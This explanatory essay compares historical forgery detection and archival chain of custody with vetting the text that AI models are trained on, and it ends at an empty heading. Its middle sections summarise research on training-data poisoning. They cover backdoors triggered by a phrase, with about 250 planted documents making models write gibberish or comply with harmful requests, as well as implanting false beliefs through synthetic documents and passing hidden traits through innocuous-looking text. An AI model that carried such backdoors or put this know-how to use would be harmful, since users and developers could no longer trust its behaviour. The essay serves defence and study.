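# Authenticating documents before AI training: what the history of forgery detection offers

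## What authenticating a document means, and how text reaches an AI model

Authenticating a document means establishing that the person named as its author wrote it, on the date and in the place stated. Historians, archivists and forensic examiners have developed tests for this over several centuries, at first because charters and deeds determined who held a right or privilege, and later because histories depend on reliable sources. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now have a related problem. A model learns from a training corpus, a collection of text that may include millions of books, articles and web pages. Developers take nearly all of it on trust, and hardly anyone checks whether a text's stated author and date are correct. Could the historian's tests help a developer who is about to train on such a collection?

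### Authentic, reliable and complete

Archivists distinguish authenticity from reliability, although in ordinary speech an authentic document is also a trustworthy one. The archival scholar Luciana Duranti, in *Reliability and Authenticity*, calls a record authentic when it is the document it claims to be and nobody has manipulated, substituted or falsified it since its maker finished it. A record is reliable when a reader can treat it as the fact it records. For example, an official can accept a reliable certificate of citizenship as sufficient proof that the holder is a citizen. Reliability depends on how strict a procedure the record's makers followed and how complete the record is. A complete record has every element that its legal system requires, most often a date and a signature. Little of the text in a training corpus is produced by such a procedure, so for training data it is more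 useful to call a document "reliable" in the looser sense that its statements are likely to be true.

A document can have one of these properties and lack another. A birth certificate issued according to all the rules is authentic even if a clerk wrote the wrong date on it. A forged document can also have true contents. Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, describes medieval owners who lost their documents to fire or war and forged replacements, with counterfeit seals, that repeated the terms of the originals and so recorded real rights. An unsigned form can be authentic and true but incomplete. A careful forger of imperial privileges will produce a complete document, with every formula that the emperor's writing office prescribed.

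Duranti's modern example is an electronic message with a digital seal and a time stamp. The seal is good evidence that nobody has changed the message since it was sent, but no evidence that the sender knew the facts or had any duty to get them right.

### External evidence, internal evidence and the origin of diplomatics

Examiners use two kinds of evidence. External evidence is everything about a document apart from its words, including the parchment or paper, the ink, the handwriting, the seal and the provenance, which is the record of where the document came from and who has held it. Internal evidence comes from the text itself, including its vocabulary, its standard phrases, the order of its parts and the facts it mentions. Examiners may find an anachronism in either kind, meaning a word, fact, material or technique that did not exist at the document's claimed date.

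By Duranti's account, ancient law held that a document acquired authenticity from being kept in a temple, treasury or public archive. People eventually exploited this by bringing forgeries to the records offices. In the sixth century, Justinian's civil code introduced practical rules for recognising forgeries, but the rules covered only the outward form of documents from the lawmakers' own time. Scholars did not begin to test the older documents that people used to support political and religious claims until the humanist period. In the fifteenth century, the humanist Lorenzo Valla proved that the Donation of Constantine, a supposed fourth-century grant from the emperor to the pope, was a forgery.

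Diplomatics, the systematic study of the form, wording and production of documents, grew out of a scholarly quarrel over monastic charters. In 1675 Daniel van Papenbroeck, one of a group of Jesuits in Antwerp who were separating fact from legend in the lives of the saints, published general principles for judging old parchments. He then applied them to the charters of the Frankish kings and declared a charter of Dagobert I false, wrongly in Duranti's view. That cast doubt on all the surviving charters of the Merovingian dynasty, most of which belonged to the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. The Benedictine monk Jean Mabillon responded in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, which sorted about two hundred documents into broad classes and examined their material, ink, language, script, punctuation, abbreviations, formulas, signatures and seals.

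Papenbroeck stated the rules rigorously but, if Duranti is right, still used them to condemn a genuine document. Examiners now call such an error a false positive, and anyone who plans to delete text from a corpus because of a test result has reason to measure how often the test makes this error. When Mabillon replied, he had a large group of comparable documents, so a feature that looked odd in one charter could turn out to be common in its class.

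Duranti limits diplomatics to documents that people create in the course of practical business, because offices follow rules and private individuals often don't. The form of a mother's message, for example, may reveal little about it. Most of a training corpus consists of novels, treatises, newspapers and web pages, which fall outside this limit. The practice of examining a document feature by feature carries over to them most easily.

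### One book's route from shelf to model

Libraries are an important source of old text for training, and some developers also buy printed books and scan them. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes how Harvard's library turned part of its holdings into a public dataset of 983,004 volumes, including the *Memoir of Isaac Richardson*. The copy on the shelf has all the evidence that could help authenticate it: paper, binding, type, any stamps and shelf marks librarians have added, and a place in a collection whose staff can look up how it got there.

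The first step is scanning, which Google began doing with Harvard's books in 2006. A page image preserves the typeface, the layout and any handwriting in the margin, but not the paper or the binding. The *Memoir* is a short book, yet its file contains 692 page images. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, later removed 560 of them as repeats, leaving 132.

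Optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of page images into machine-readable text, then drops the typeface and most of the layout and introduces errors. Library stamps and handwritten shelf marks regularly cause garbled characters. Cargnelutti and colleagues released the text when they launched the dataset and postponed the images, so a developer who downloads the *Memoir* gets the text but not the page images. The volume's barcode stays attached to the text, so an examiner can still find the library's copy and, for many volumes, the page images in HathiTrust, a shared digital library.

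The catalogue supplies the metadata, or data about the document such as its author, title and date. This is most of the external evidence that reaches a developer, and it has large gaps. Cargnelutti and colleagues could extract a usable year for about 68 percent of the records in the full collection. Many of the other records had a blank or partly unknown date, or belonged to periodicals, for which the catalogue dates the whole series, making it hard to date a single volume.

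The next step is cleaning the text. Lowry-Duda and colleagues deleted about 434 million page numbers and 273 million lines of running heads and footers from the collection, because these interrupt sentences once the page breaks are gone. They separated title pages, copyright pages and indexes from the main text, but kept and labelled them. All of this material is useful to an examiner. A jump in the page numbers is a sign of a missing or inserted leaf, and the copyright page usually gives the true date of a reprint.

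Other developers remove more, with good reason. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, wanted a corpus with no text from after 1913. A modern library's stamp in an old book is modern text, so they removed ownership stamps, donors' notes, catalogue numbers and publishers' imprint lines. An archivist would call several of these marks evidence of custody. Developers could preserve that evidence without training on it by storing the marks in a separate field.

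Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, generally improves a model's performance, and many pipelines for web text discard every near-copy they find. Cargnelutti and colleagues identified 41,366 volumes as likely near-duplicates of others in the collection, but listed them and left them in. Keeping them can help with authentication because a second copy may serve as an exemplar, a sample accepted as genuine against which an examiner compares a doubtful one. If a pipeline keeps only one copy, an examiner can no longer compare the copies for differences.

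The labels may also be gone by the time training starts. *BART Dataset v3*, a corpus of 146,031 documents made from the Harvard books for a model with a 1930 cutoff, has a single column of text and no separate fields for author, date or barcode. Training breaks the text into word fragments called tokens and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the next token well. The finished model contains no index of which document a fact came from. Internal evidence therefore survives fairly well, apart from OCR errors, but some external evidence is lost at almost every stage, so it is best to examine a book before the last export.

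### Six ways a document can be false

Forgery is the familiar case. A corpus can go wrong in other ways, several of which involve no intention to deceive.

1. A document is forged outright when somebody makes the whole of it to pass as the work of another person or another time, as with the Donation of Constantine.

2. A planted document is a false one that somebody has placed in a genuine collection, where it borrows the collection's good name. The people who took forgeries to ancient records offices were doing this. The counterpart in machine learning is data poisoning: placing documents in a training corpus in order to change how the model behaves.

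3. An altered or interpolated document has a genuine core with later changes or insertions. The historian Lorna Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, followed a chatbot's link to a supposed scholarly resource and found a neo-Nazi edition of *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic German children's book of 1938, with a preface honouring its publisher as a martyr. A catalogue date of 1938 would be right for the story and wrong for the preface. Software can interpolate as well. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, found that newer AI-based transcription systems, though more accurate than older OCR, tended to insert modern facts into historical texts.

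4. A misdated document is genuine in its wording but has the wrong date attached, commonly because a cataloguer recorded the first year of a journal and a program applied it to every volume.

5. Some text is machine-written but presented as human. When Waddington asked Google's Gemini to analyse a passage from *Mein Kampf*, it produced a plausible essay that assigned the passage to the British military writer Liddell Hart and dated it to 1932. Had someone posted that essay under a historian's name, it would belong here. With an honest label, the same essay would be authentic and merely wrong.

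6. An authentic but untrue document really has the author, date and origin it bears, and its statements are false. The original *Der Giftpilz* is one: a real book of 1938, full of lies about Jews.

A single document can fall under several of these headings, and some kinds harm a model far more than others. Tests of authenticity are aimed at the first five. They don't help with the sixth, because confirming the author and date shows only who wrote the falsehood and when. A developer who wants to train a model on what people believed in 1938 may even be right to include *Der Giftpilz*.

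### Historical language models as a test of dating

With most corpora, it is hard to tell after training whether misdated documents got in. An ordinary model is meant to learn from text of both 1890 and 1960, so a 1960 book labelled 1890 leaves no visible trace in its answers. Misdated documents do leave a trace in an unusual type called a historical or vintage language model, which developers train only on text from before a chosen year. Researchers want such models partly to study forecasting, because a modern model that seems to predict the First World War from 1913 newspapers may be drawing on later text in its training data.

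Several language models have been trained on text from before a cutoff date. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters, and its corpus of 54 billion tokens ends in 1913. The Ranke-4B models have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a Polish corpus of 3.1 billion words from before 1918 and models trained on it.

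When a model's training text has a cutoff year, developers can check the dating of that text by questioning the model. If the model's answers show knowledge of events after that year, later text or knowledge has entered somewhere, a fault known as temporal leakage. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, although its developers had filtered the corpus for anachronisms. Levine and colleagues say such material can get in through modern documents with wrong dates and through old documents with later introductions or footnotes. These are again cases of misdating and interpolation.

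Luo and colleagues went further and traced leaks to their sources. Some versions of TypewriterLM gave answers that reflected the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 or the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both leaks came from volumes of long-running series that had begun before 1913. The date filter had passed these volumes because it followed a cataloguing convention and used the series' first year. Tracing errors this way is about as close as machine learning has come to how an archivist works through a doubtful file.

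The test detects only text written after the model's cutoff, so with a cutoff of 1913 it would miss a letter forged in 1890 and dated 1790. A leak may also come from the later stage in which developers teach the model to hold a conversation, often with the help of a modern model. And if the model can recall little of its corpus, the test will miss most of the later text that slipped in. In the same set of questions, the best-scoring version of TypewriterLM gave fully correct answers about only 6.2 percent of the events before its cutoff, against 0.1 percent of those after it.

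## Deciding which false documents matter to a model

A historian examines a charter to learn whether it is genuine, since one forgery can ruin an argument that rests on it. A developer has millions of documents and cannot give each the same attention. Many of the false ones probably do little harm, since a single sermon under the wrong preacher's name will hardly change what a model learns from a million books. Before choosing tests, a developer has to know which false documents would change the model and how many it would take. Researchers have measured this by deliberately putting false documents into training data, and the amounts that did harm range from a few hundred documents to many thousands, depending on the kind of harm.

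### Rare planted documents

People who poison training data often try to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary testing can easily miss it because the testers don't know the phrase. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1 percent. This made large models look fairly safe, because 0.1 percent of a very large corpus is more text than most attackers could place.

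Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and other institutions, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for how much a model needs. They also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes, so the corpora ran from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random tokens. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

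A model with the backdoor wrote normally until the trigger appeared, and then wrote gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and about equally well, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They treated a rise of 50 as a working backdoor, and the poisoned models finished with rises of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

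Two smaller experiments showed the same pattern. In the first, the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on. The second experiment tested fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows a model's main training, or pretraining. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor's success.

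The attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus, so a corpus that is 99.99 percent authentic can still be unsafe. In a corpus of 100 million documents, the remaining 0.01 percent is 10,000 documents, forty times the 250 that the attack needed. Adding clean text does not protect the model, because the attacker needs no more documents than before and each new source is another place to put them. A developer who samples the corpus at random is also unlikely to draw even one of the 250.

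Percentages are still useful for judging damage to a model's general ability to predict clean text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats the decline in that ability as a function of the share of corrupted tokens. A developer who worries about OCR noise therefore has reason to track its share of the corpus, although the number of poisoned documents is the better guide for planted triggers.

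Getting a few hundred documents into a web corpus may not be very hard. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 0.13 percent of crawled web documents could contain injected text that survives developers' cleaning. That is roughly double Wikipedia's share of one large open corpus.

The figure of 250 has limits, most of which Souly and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Writing gibberish and switching language are also simple behaviours, and a more complicated one might take more documents.

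Later work gives mixed evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues trained models on injected text that favoured one company over a rival, then gave them ordinary training as assistants. About 40 percent of the effect remained in a model of 65 million parameters, but under 15 percent in one of 709 million. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that planted behaviour succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but it did not test models at production scale. It seems safest to treat the figure of 250 documents as an order of magnitude, and to conclude that a few hundred can be enough for a simple backdoor and that a developer cannot count on a bigger corpus for protection.

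### Sets of documents that teach a false claim

Most historical forgers wanted readers to accept a claim, such as a grant of land. The closest experiments on models use synthetic document finetuning, which in effect tests forgery on a large scale. A language model writes thousands of documents that treat a false claim as established fact, and researchers then fine-tune another model on them. Anthropic researchers described the method in April 2025. Safety researchers want it for tests in which a model must hold a false belief, such as that nobody is testing it.

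Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time and usually in a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model. For each claim, they prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model used that description to generate 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The team then fine-tuned the model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible recent news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were technical (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) or absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than its square).

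In this work, "belief" refers to measurable behaviour and internal activity. Slocum and colleagues call a belief deep if the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. One false claim they tested was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model about cakes and also had it estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at the temperature in use.

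Plausible claims generally passed the behavioural tests. The models applied them in indirect tasks and defended them through four rounds of debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. They mostly kept to the claims even when the researchers told them that their training had included something false. Asking a model to reason for longer did not help much either. Models switched sides in at most 10 percent of the reasoning the team examined.

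The method worked less well for absurd claims. The model with the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the wrong law. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated shortly before it.

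A false claim is easiest to implant where the training data contains little or no text that contradicts it. If that holds for historical corpora, a set of forged letters about a minor colonial official is a greater risk than a forged dispatch in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo. Unfortunately, an examiner will also have fewer documents to compare with the letters.

Implantation typically began to work somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and the absurd claims benefited from more. Slocum and colleagues made the false documents half of a short fine-tuning run. In pretraining, the same documents would be scattered among billions of others, some of which might contradict them. Comparing these counts with the 250 documents of the backdoor experiments therefore doesn't show that false beliefs are ten times harder to plant.

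Their tests of what made the documents effective are more relevant to authentication. Historians consider who a witness was and whether the witness was in a position to know. The researchers rewrote the documents so that the claims came from famous people and institutions, from invented ones, or from nobody in particular, and found no difference in how well the model learned the claims. Signs of fakery such as an unfilled "[Name Here]" had little effect. Explicit warnings that a document was false also had little effect, except when the claim was absurd. Consistency and direct statement of the claim mattered a lot. Many different kinds of document led the model to apply a claim more widely than rewordings of a single text did. Earlier work had suggested that models learn to favour trustworthy-looking sources, so the question isn't settled, but a developer should not expect a forgery to have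 less effect on a model because its supposed author is obscure.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a compatible result for models of up to about 3 billion parameters, trained on data that contained contradictory answers. When the wrong answers all followed one coherent rule, training generally did not filter them out. The paper concludes that models fail to filter "consistent or learnable false structure, not falsehood as such". Scattered mistakes in old almanacs therefore look less worrying than a smaller group of forgeries that support one another. When several witnesses agree, historians try to find out whether they have a common source, which a check that looks at one document at a time cannot do.

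In a follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) taught a model to accept false facts in general. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a label stating the relevant fact. Then they put a new false fact in the label and asked simple questions about it. The model treated the new fact as its own knowledge in 9 percent of answers before training, 65 percent after training on 100 facts, and 86 percent after training on 10,000. These beliefs were shallower than those from training on a single fact, and the model gave them up more readily when a user pushed back.

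For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. These models became worse at telling real things, such as places, from invented ones, while their scores on three standard tests of ability hardly changed. False documents can evidently do damage beyond the claim they were written to support, and a developer who looks only at test scores may not notice.

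Real misinformation has similar effects. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some of the models no longer gave the posts' inflated number but still asserted that people had been arrested for arson. Misleading wording was enough to produce this assertion even when the training text kept the number at 24. In a separate game about capital cities, the model answered direct questions about some facts correctly but still leaned towards the false answer in later choices, so direct questions alone will miss part of the harm.

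If the account holders really wrote those posts, the posts are authentic but untrue, and authentication would not remove them. Such documents may well outnumber forgeries in a web corpus.

### Traits that pass through innocent-looking text

In the earlier cases, a reader who saw the right document could notice gibberish or a false statement, but subliminal learning leaves no such sign. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in 2026. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the lists. According to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with a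 broad tendency to harmful behaviour also passed it on through numbers.

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for the case in which teacher and student start from the same internal numbers. The teacher's preference is a small shift in those numbers that slightly affects everything the teacher writes. Training the student to imitate the teacher's output, even on an unrelated subject, tends to move the student's numbers in the same direction and so give the student the same preference.

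Gisler and colleagues found the effect in ordinary prose. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness and discarded the loose ones, and a keyword filter removed any that hinted at the animal. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano then trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. Its preference for the chosen animal rose by 19.1 points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles, compared with a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The effect was small for elephants and wolves, and there was no clear effect for owls. Most surprisingly, a dolphin-loving teacher's faithful paraphrases of sentences insulting dolphins still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points.

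An examiner who compared each of those paraphrases with its original would find almost nothing wrong. Simple statistics may not help either. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment and trained a classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. The classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the effects could be large. In one model from the Qwen family, the share of answers that named Donald Trump as a favourite politician rose from about 0.06 percent to about 78 percent.

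This is a strong argument for keeping provenance records. A developer who knows which model produced a batch of text can test that model for unwanted traits and drop the batch if the tests find any. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking and testing together may still work as a defence where inspecting the content fails. A record alone is not enough, because it identifies the model but doesn't show whether the model has a bad trait. The record can also be wrong if someone has passed off one model's output as another's or as human writing.

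Machine inspection might eventually detect some of the data that carries a hidden trait. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) computed the adjustments that such data would make to a model and found that they line up with the direction of the trait. An examiner would presumably need to suspect a particular trait before looking for it this way.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) suggests another possible test, based on how often each number appears. The researchers generated lists that matched a biased teacher model's number frequencies but put the numbers in random order. In small Pythia models, these lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the original effect, so the frequencies carried much of the signal. In OLMo models, they kept only 5 to 36 percent. To use frequencies as a test, an examiner would also need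 clean text from the same teacher model for comparison.

Researchers disagree about how common subliminal learning is outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) call it fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights fixed. In their experiments, the effect appeared at some add-on sizes and not others, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. One student model named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when the questions came with the same standing instruction as its training examples, and in 12.9 percent when they came with none. They found no effect in the model Llama 3.1, and van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in another model, Ministral.

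Tang and colleagues disagree about whole-model training, because they found transfer with it in a small model. They also found transfer between models with different starting points, training data and designs, though it was much weaker, so a developer cannot rule it out by choosing a teacher from another family. When teacher and student were copies of one Pythia model, 97 percent of the students ended with a stronger preference than every student in the comparison group, and their median gain was 35.3 points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, the figures were 14 percent and 2.5 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes the effect as most consistent between models of common origin.

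In all of these experiments, a student also learned from one teacher at a time. A web corpus mixes the output of many models with a lot of human writing, which would probably weaken any single trait. The risk is clearest for developers who generate training text with their own models, because the teacher and student are then closely related. Scanned books carry little risk of this kind unless a model has transcribed or tidied the text. None of these researchers tested OCR correction, which gives a model far less freedom than paraphrasing, but recording which software processed each book takes little effort.

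### Matching the threat to the aim

Whether a false document matters also depends on what the developer wants from the model. Suppose a publisher reissued an 1850 diary in 1975 with an accurate modern introduction, and the catalogue gives the date as 1850. The introduction slightly helps a model that answers general questions. But it exposes a historical model with a 1913 cutoff to later events, and the more accurate it is, the more the model learns about them. A forgery made before 1913 does not violate that cutoff, although it could mislead a historian who uses the model to study the period the forgery is supposed to come from.

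Some developers want only human-written text, perhaps to study how people write or to avoid inheriting traits from other models. They would reject even a true, well-written and correctly dated article if a model wrote it. The table shows which kinds of falsity defeat each aim and the amounts researchers have found to matter.

| Aim | Falsity that defeats it | Amount that mattered | Falsity that matters less |
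|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Forged, altered or machine-written documents that agree on a false claim; authentic documents with false contents | About 2,000 to 10,000 documents per claim in the fine-tuning tests by Slocum and colleagues | Wrong author or date on a document whose statements are true |
| Security | Planted documents, especially with a hidden trigger; text from a model with harmful traits | About 250 documents for the simple backdoor of Souly and colleagues; 10,000 paraphrases for the traits that Gisler and colleagues studied | Honest cataloguing errors; scattered mistakes of fact |
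| Strict date cutoff | Later documents with early dates; later introductions, notes or software insertions in old texts; recent forgeries of old documents | No measured threshold; misdated volumes of long-running series caused leaks in TypewriterLM | Forgeries and falsehoods from before the cutoff |
| Human-only text | Machine-written text under a human name; passages that software has added or reworded | Any amount breaks the rule | Forgeries by people, of any date |

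## Tracing who has held a document

A few hundred planted documents can be enough to harm a model, and no developer can read millions of texts to find them. Archivists start with an easier check before they study a document's wording or ink. They ask who has held it since it was made, and whether any holder could have altered or replaced it. This sequence of holders is called the chain of custody. One custody check can cover a whole collection, which makes the method attractive for training data, but forgers have learned to exploit the assumptions it rests on.

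### Why archivists trust official custody

Suppose a government office sends a letter, files its own copy, and hands the file to a public archive decades later. Only a few officials had access to the file in that time, and most had no reason to change it. A forger would have needed that access and would have had to act without colleagues noticing. An archivist therefore presumes the copy is genuine unless something about it raises doubt.

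The British archivist Hilary Jenkinson saw freedom from suspicion of tampering as a defining quality of archives. He held that they have this quality "by reason of their subsequent history", as quoted in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026), a report from a group led by the Library of Congress. The officials who wrote the records were doing a job, not addressing historians, and those who kept them had no stake in what historians would later argue about.

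Archivists also keep the records of one office together instead of sorting them by subject, a principle called *respect des fonds*. This provides a second kind of evidence, because a planted letter often lacks the related records usually filed with a genuine one, such as the letter it answers, the reply, and perhaps a clerk's note about both. Developers commonly shuffle documents before training, so anyone who wants to use this evidence has to do so before the shuffle.

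The presumption depends on few people having the opportunity to tamper with a file, so it is weaker for files in a public archive, which exists to give people access to them.

### Forgeries at the UK National Archives

Sometime between 2000 and 2005, somebody placed forged documents in the files of the UK National Archives, which keeps government records going back to the Domesday Book. Lewis, in *Writer based books on forged national archive files*, reported 29 forgeries in 12 files. The National Archives' *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records*, the catalogue entry for the removed papers, also lists 12 files in which laboratory tests confirmed forgeries. It lists two more files, from which the archive removed six untested documents because their format, dating and style resembled those of the proven forgeries.

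All 29 forgeries supported claims in three books by the historian Martin Allen. *Hidden Agenda* (2000) argued that the Duke of Windsor had helped Germany conquer France by leaking secrets, and relied on five forgeries, including a supposed letter from the Duke to Hitler. *The Hitler/Hess Deception* (2003) described a British intelligence plot to fool senior Nazis with false peace talks. *Himmler's Secret War* (2005) claimed that British agents had murdered Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, on Churchill's orders. The accepted account is that Himmler killed himself hours after British troops captured him in May 1945.

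The archive had an early warning in October 2004, when an eminent historian of the Second World War wrote to cast doubt on some of the documents. Staff made a limited examination but drew no firm conclusion. The following June, Ben Fenton, a journalist at the *Daily Telegraph*, raised similar doubts about papers cited in the Himmler book. His newspaper offered to pay for a private laboratory to test five of them, and the archive agreed, provided it could supervise. Audrey Giles, a former head of Scotland Yard's Questioned Documents unit, examined the five papers and found that all of them were forgeries.

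The archive then looked at other documents that Allen had cited and sent more of them to government laboratories. It called in the police when the count reached 17.

The workmanship was poor. By Lewis's account, the forger had added letterheads with a laser printer, pencilled the signatures before inking over them, and typed all 29 documents on four typewriters. Some of the language was conspicuously modern. Fenton later described the textual faults in the *Financial Times*, and History News Network's *Martin Allen* reproduces part of his account. In a letter dated October 1943, for example, the diplomat Victor Mallet calls himself His Majesty's Ambassador in Sweden, but his title at the time was Envoy Extraordinary and Minister Plenipotentiary, and he was very unlikely to get it wrong. One of the archive's experts also told the police that the forgeries were in files that had little or nothing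 to do with their contents.

A developer who had only the text could still find several of these clues. Mallet's wrong title would survive scanning and OCR, and so would the mismatch with the surrounding file if the developer kept the file together. The laser printing and the pencil lines would be lost, because finding them requires examining the ink and paper. An examiner can detect the shared typewriters only by comparing documents from several departments side by side.

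None of this took advanced science to notice, yet three published books relied on the documents, and the archive missed the problems when it first looked. This is probably partly because the documents were in government files at Kew, where readers have little reason to suspect that a letter is forged.

Allen denied any part in the forgeries. He told the *Telegraph* that he thought somebody had set him up but had no idea who, according to Taipei Times' *Himmler assassination documents faked* (2005). Lewis reports that Allen is thought to be the only person who had checked out all the files involved. Allen told the police that he had read every file that might touch on his subjects, so he was naturally the one who found the documents. He later suggested that somebody had removed the originals after he saw them and substituted clumsy copies to discredit him. After a 13-month police investigation,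 the Crown Prosecution Service decided that a prosecution was not in the public interest, partly because of Allen's failing health. No court has decided who made the forgeries or put them in the files.

Allen's theory of a substitution may be far-fetched, but a log of who ordered each file could not disprove it, because such a log doesn't record which pages were in the file when the reader opened it and when he returned it. To know that, the archive would have needed a page-by-page inventory from before the first forgery.

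History News Network's *British police start inquiry into archives forgery* reports that, until the scandal, the archive's security measures had all aimed to stop people from smuggling documents out. Nobody had planned for a visitor bringing one in. The archive later introduced regular patrols of the reading rooms and, in 2008, security cameras. It also moved the forgeries into a separate series, which readers can still consult.

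The National Archives knows of no such cases in its own history before 2005, but the evidence it offers is thin. It points out that the index to an official history of the institution has no entry for forgeries. An archive watching only for theft would have had few chances to find forgeries. Fenton, whom Lincoln Daily News (2008) quotes on "the poisoning of the well", was concerned that the affair had damaged the credibility of the whole archive.

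### False records in art archives and an altered pardon

John Drewe, a British con man, used archives to support the forged paintings he sold. From the mid-1980s he sold fakes by John Myatt, a struggling artist who painted about 200 imitations of Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and other modern painters. Buyers want to see a painting's provenance, so Drewe forged receipts and letters from supposed previous owners. He also gained access to art archives, including those of the Tate Gallery and the Victoria and Albert Museum, and planted false records there. For example, he inserted photographs of Myatt's pictures into old exhibition catalogues. A careful dealer who checked the archive would then find the painting there. A London court sentenced Drewe to six years in prison in 1999.

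The dealer in this story did what a custody check requires, but the seller had written the record the dealer consulted. Dataset hosting sites have a similar weakness, because the person who uploads a dataset usually also writes its description. A developer who reads that the texts are nineteenth-century letters has only the uploader's word for it.

In 1998 Thomas Lowry, a retired psychiatrist who wrote about the Civil War, announced that he had found a pardon by Abraham Lincoln in the US National Archives. It was for Patrick Murphy, a Union soldier sentenced to death for desertion. The pardon was dated April 14, 1865, the day John Wilkes Booth shot Lincoln, so it seemed to be one of the president's last official acts. Trevor Plante, an archivist, eventually grew suspicious of the 5 in 1865, which looked darker than the rest of the date. An edition of Lincoln's works from the 1950s gave the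 year as 1864.

In January 2011 the National Archives announced that Lowry had confessed in writing to bringing a fountain pen into the research room and changing the 4 to a 5. Lowry soon withdrew the confession and said federal agents had pressured him into it. The time limit for prosecuting him had passed, but the archive banned him for life.

Murphy's pardon was a genuine document with Lincoln's real signature, and it had never left official custody, so a custody check would have passed it despite the wrong date. The printed edition exposed the change because its editors had copied the date decades earlier, and no one in the research room could alter that copy.

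A chain of custody normally lists the institutions that held a document but not the readers they admitted. It also encourages people to trust a document because they trust the archive that holds it. Once a book cites a file at Kew, the reference number looks like proof, and later writers may repeat the claim without seeing the document. Developers do much the same when they accept everything from a reputable website. The site's name is little help in judging a comment, a guest article or a stranger's recent edit. To judge those, a developer would need to know who could write to the page as well as who owned it.

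### Hashes and signed timestamps

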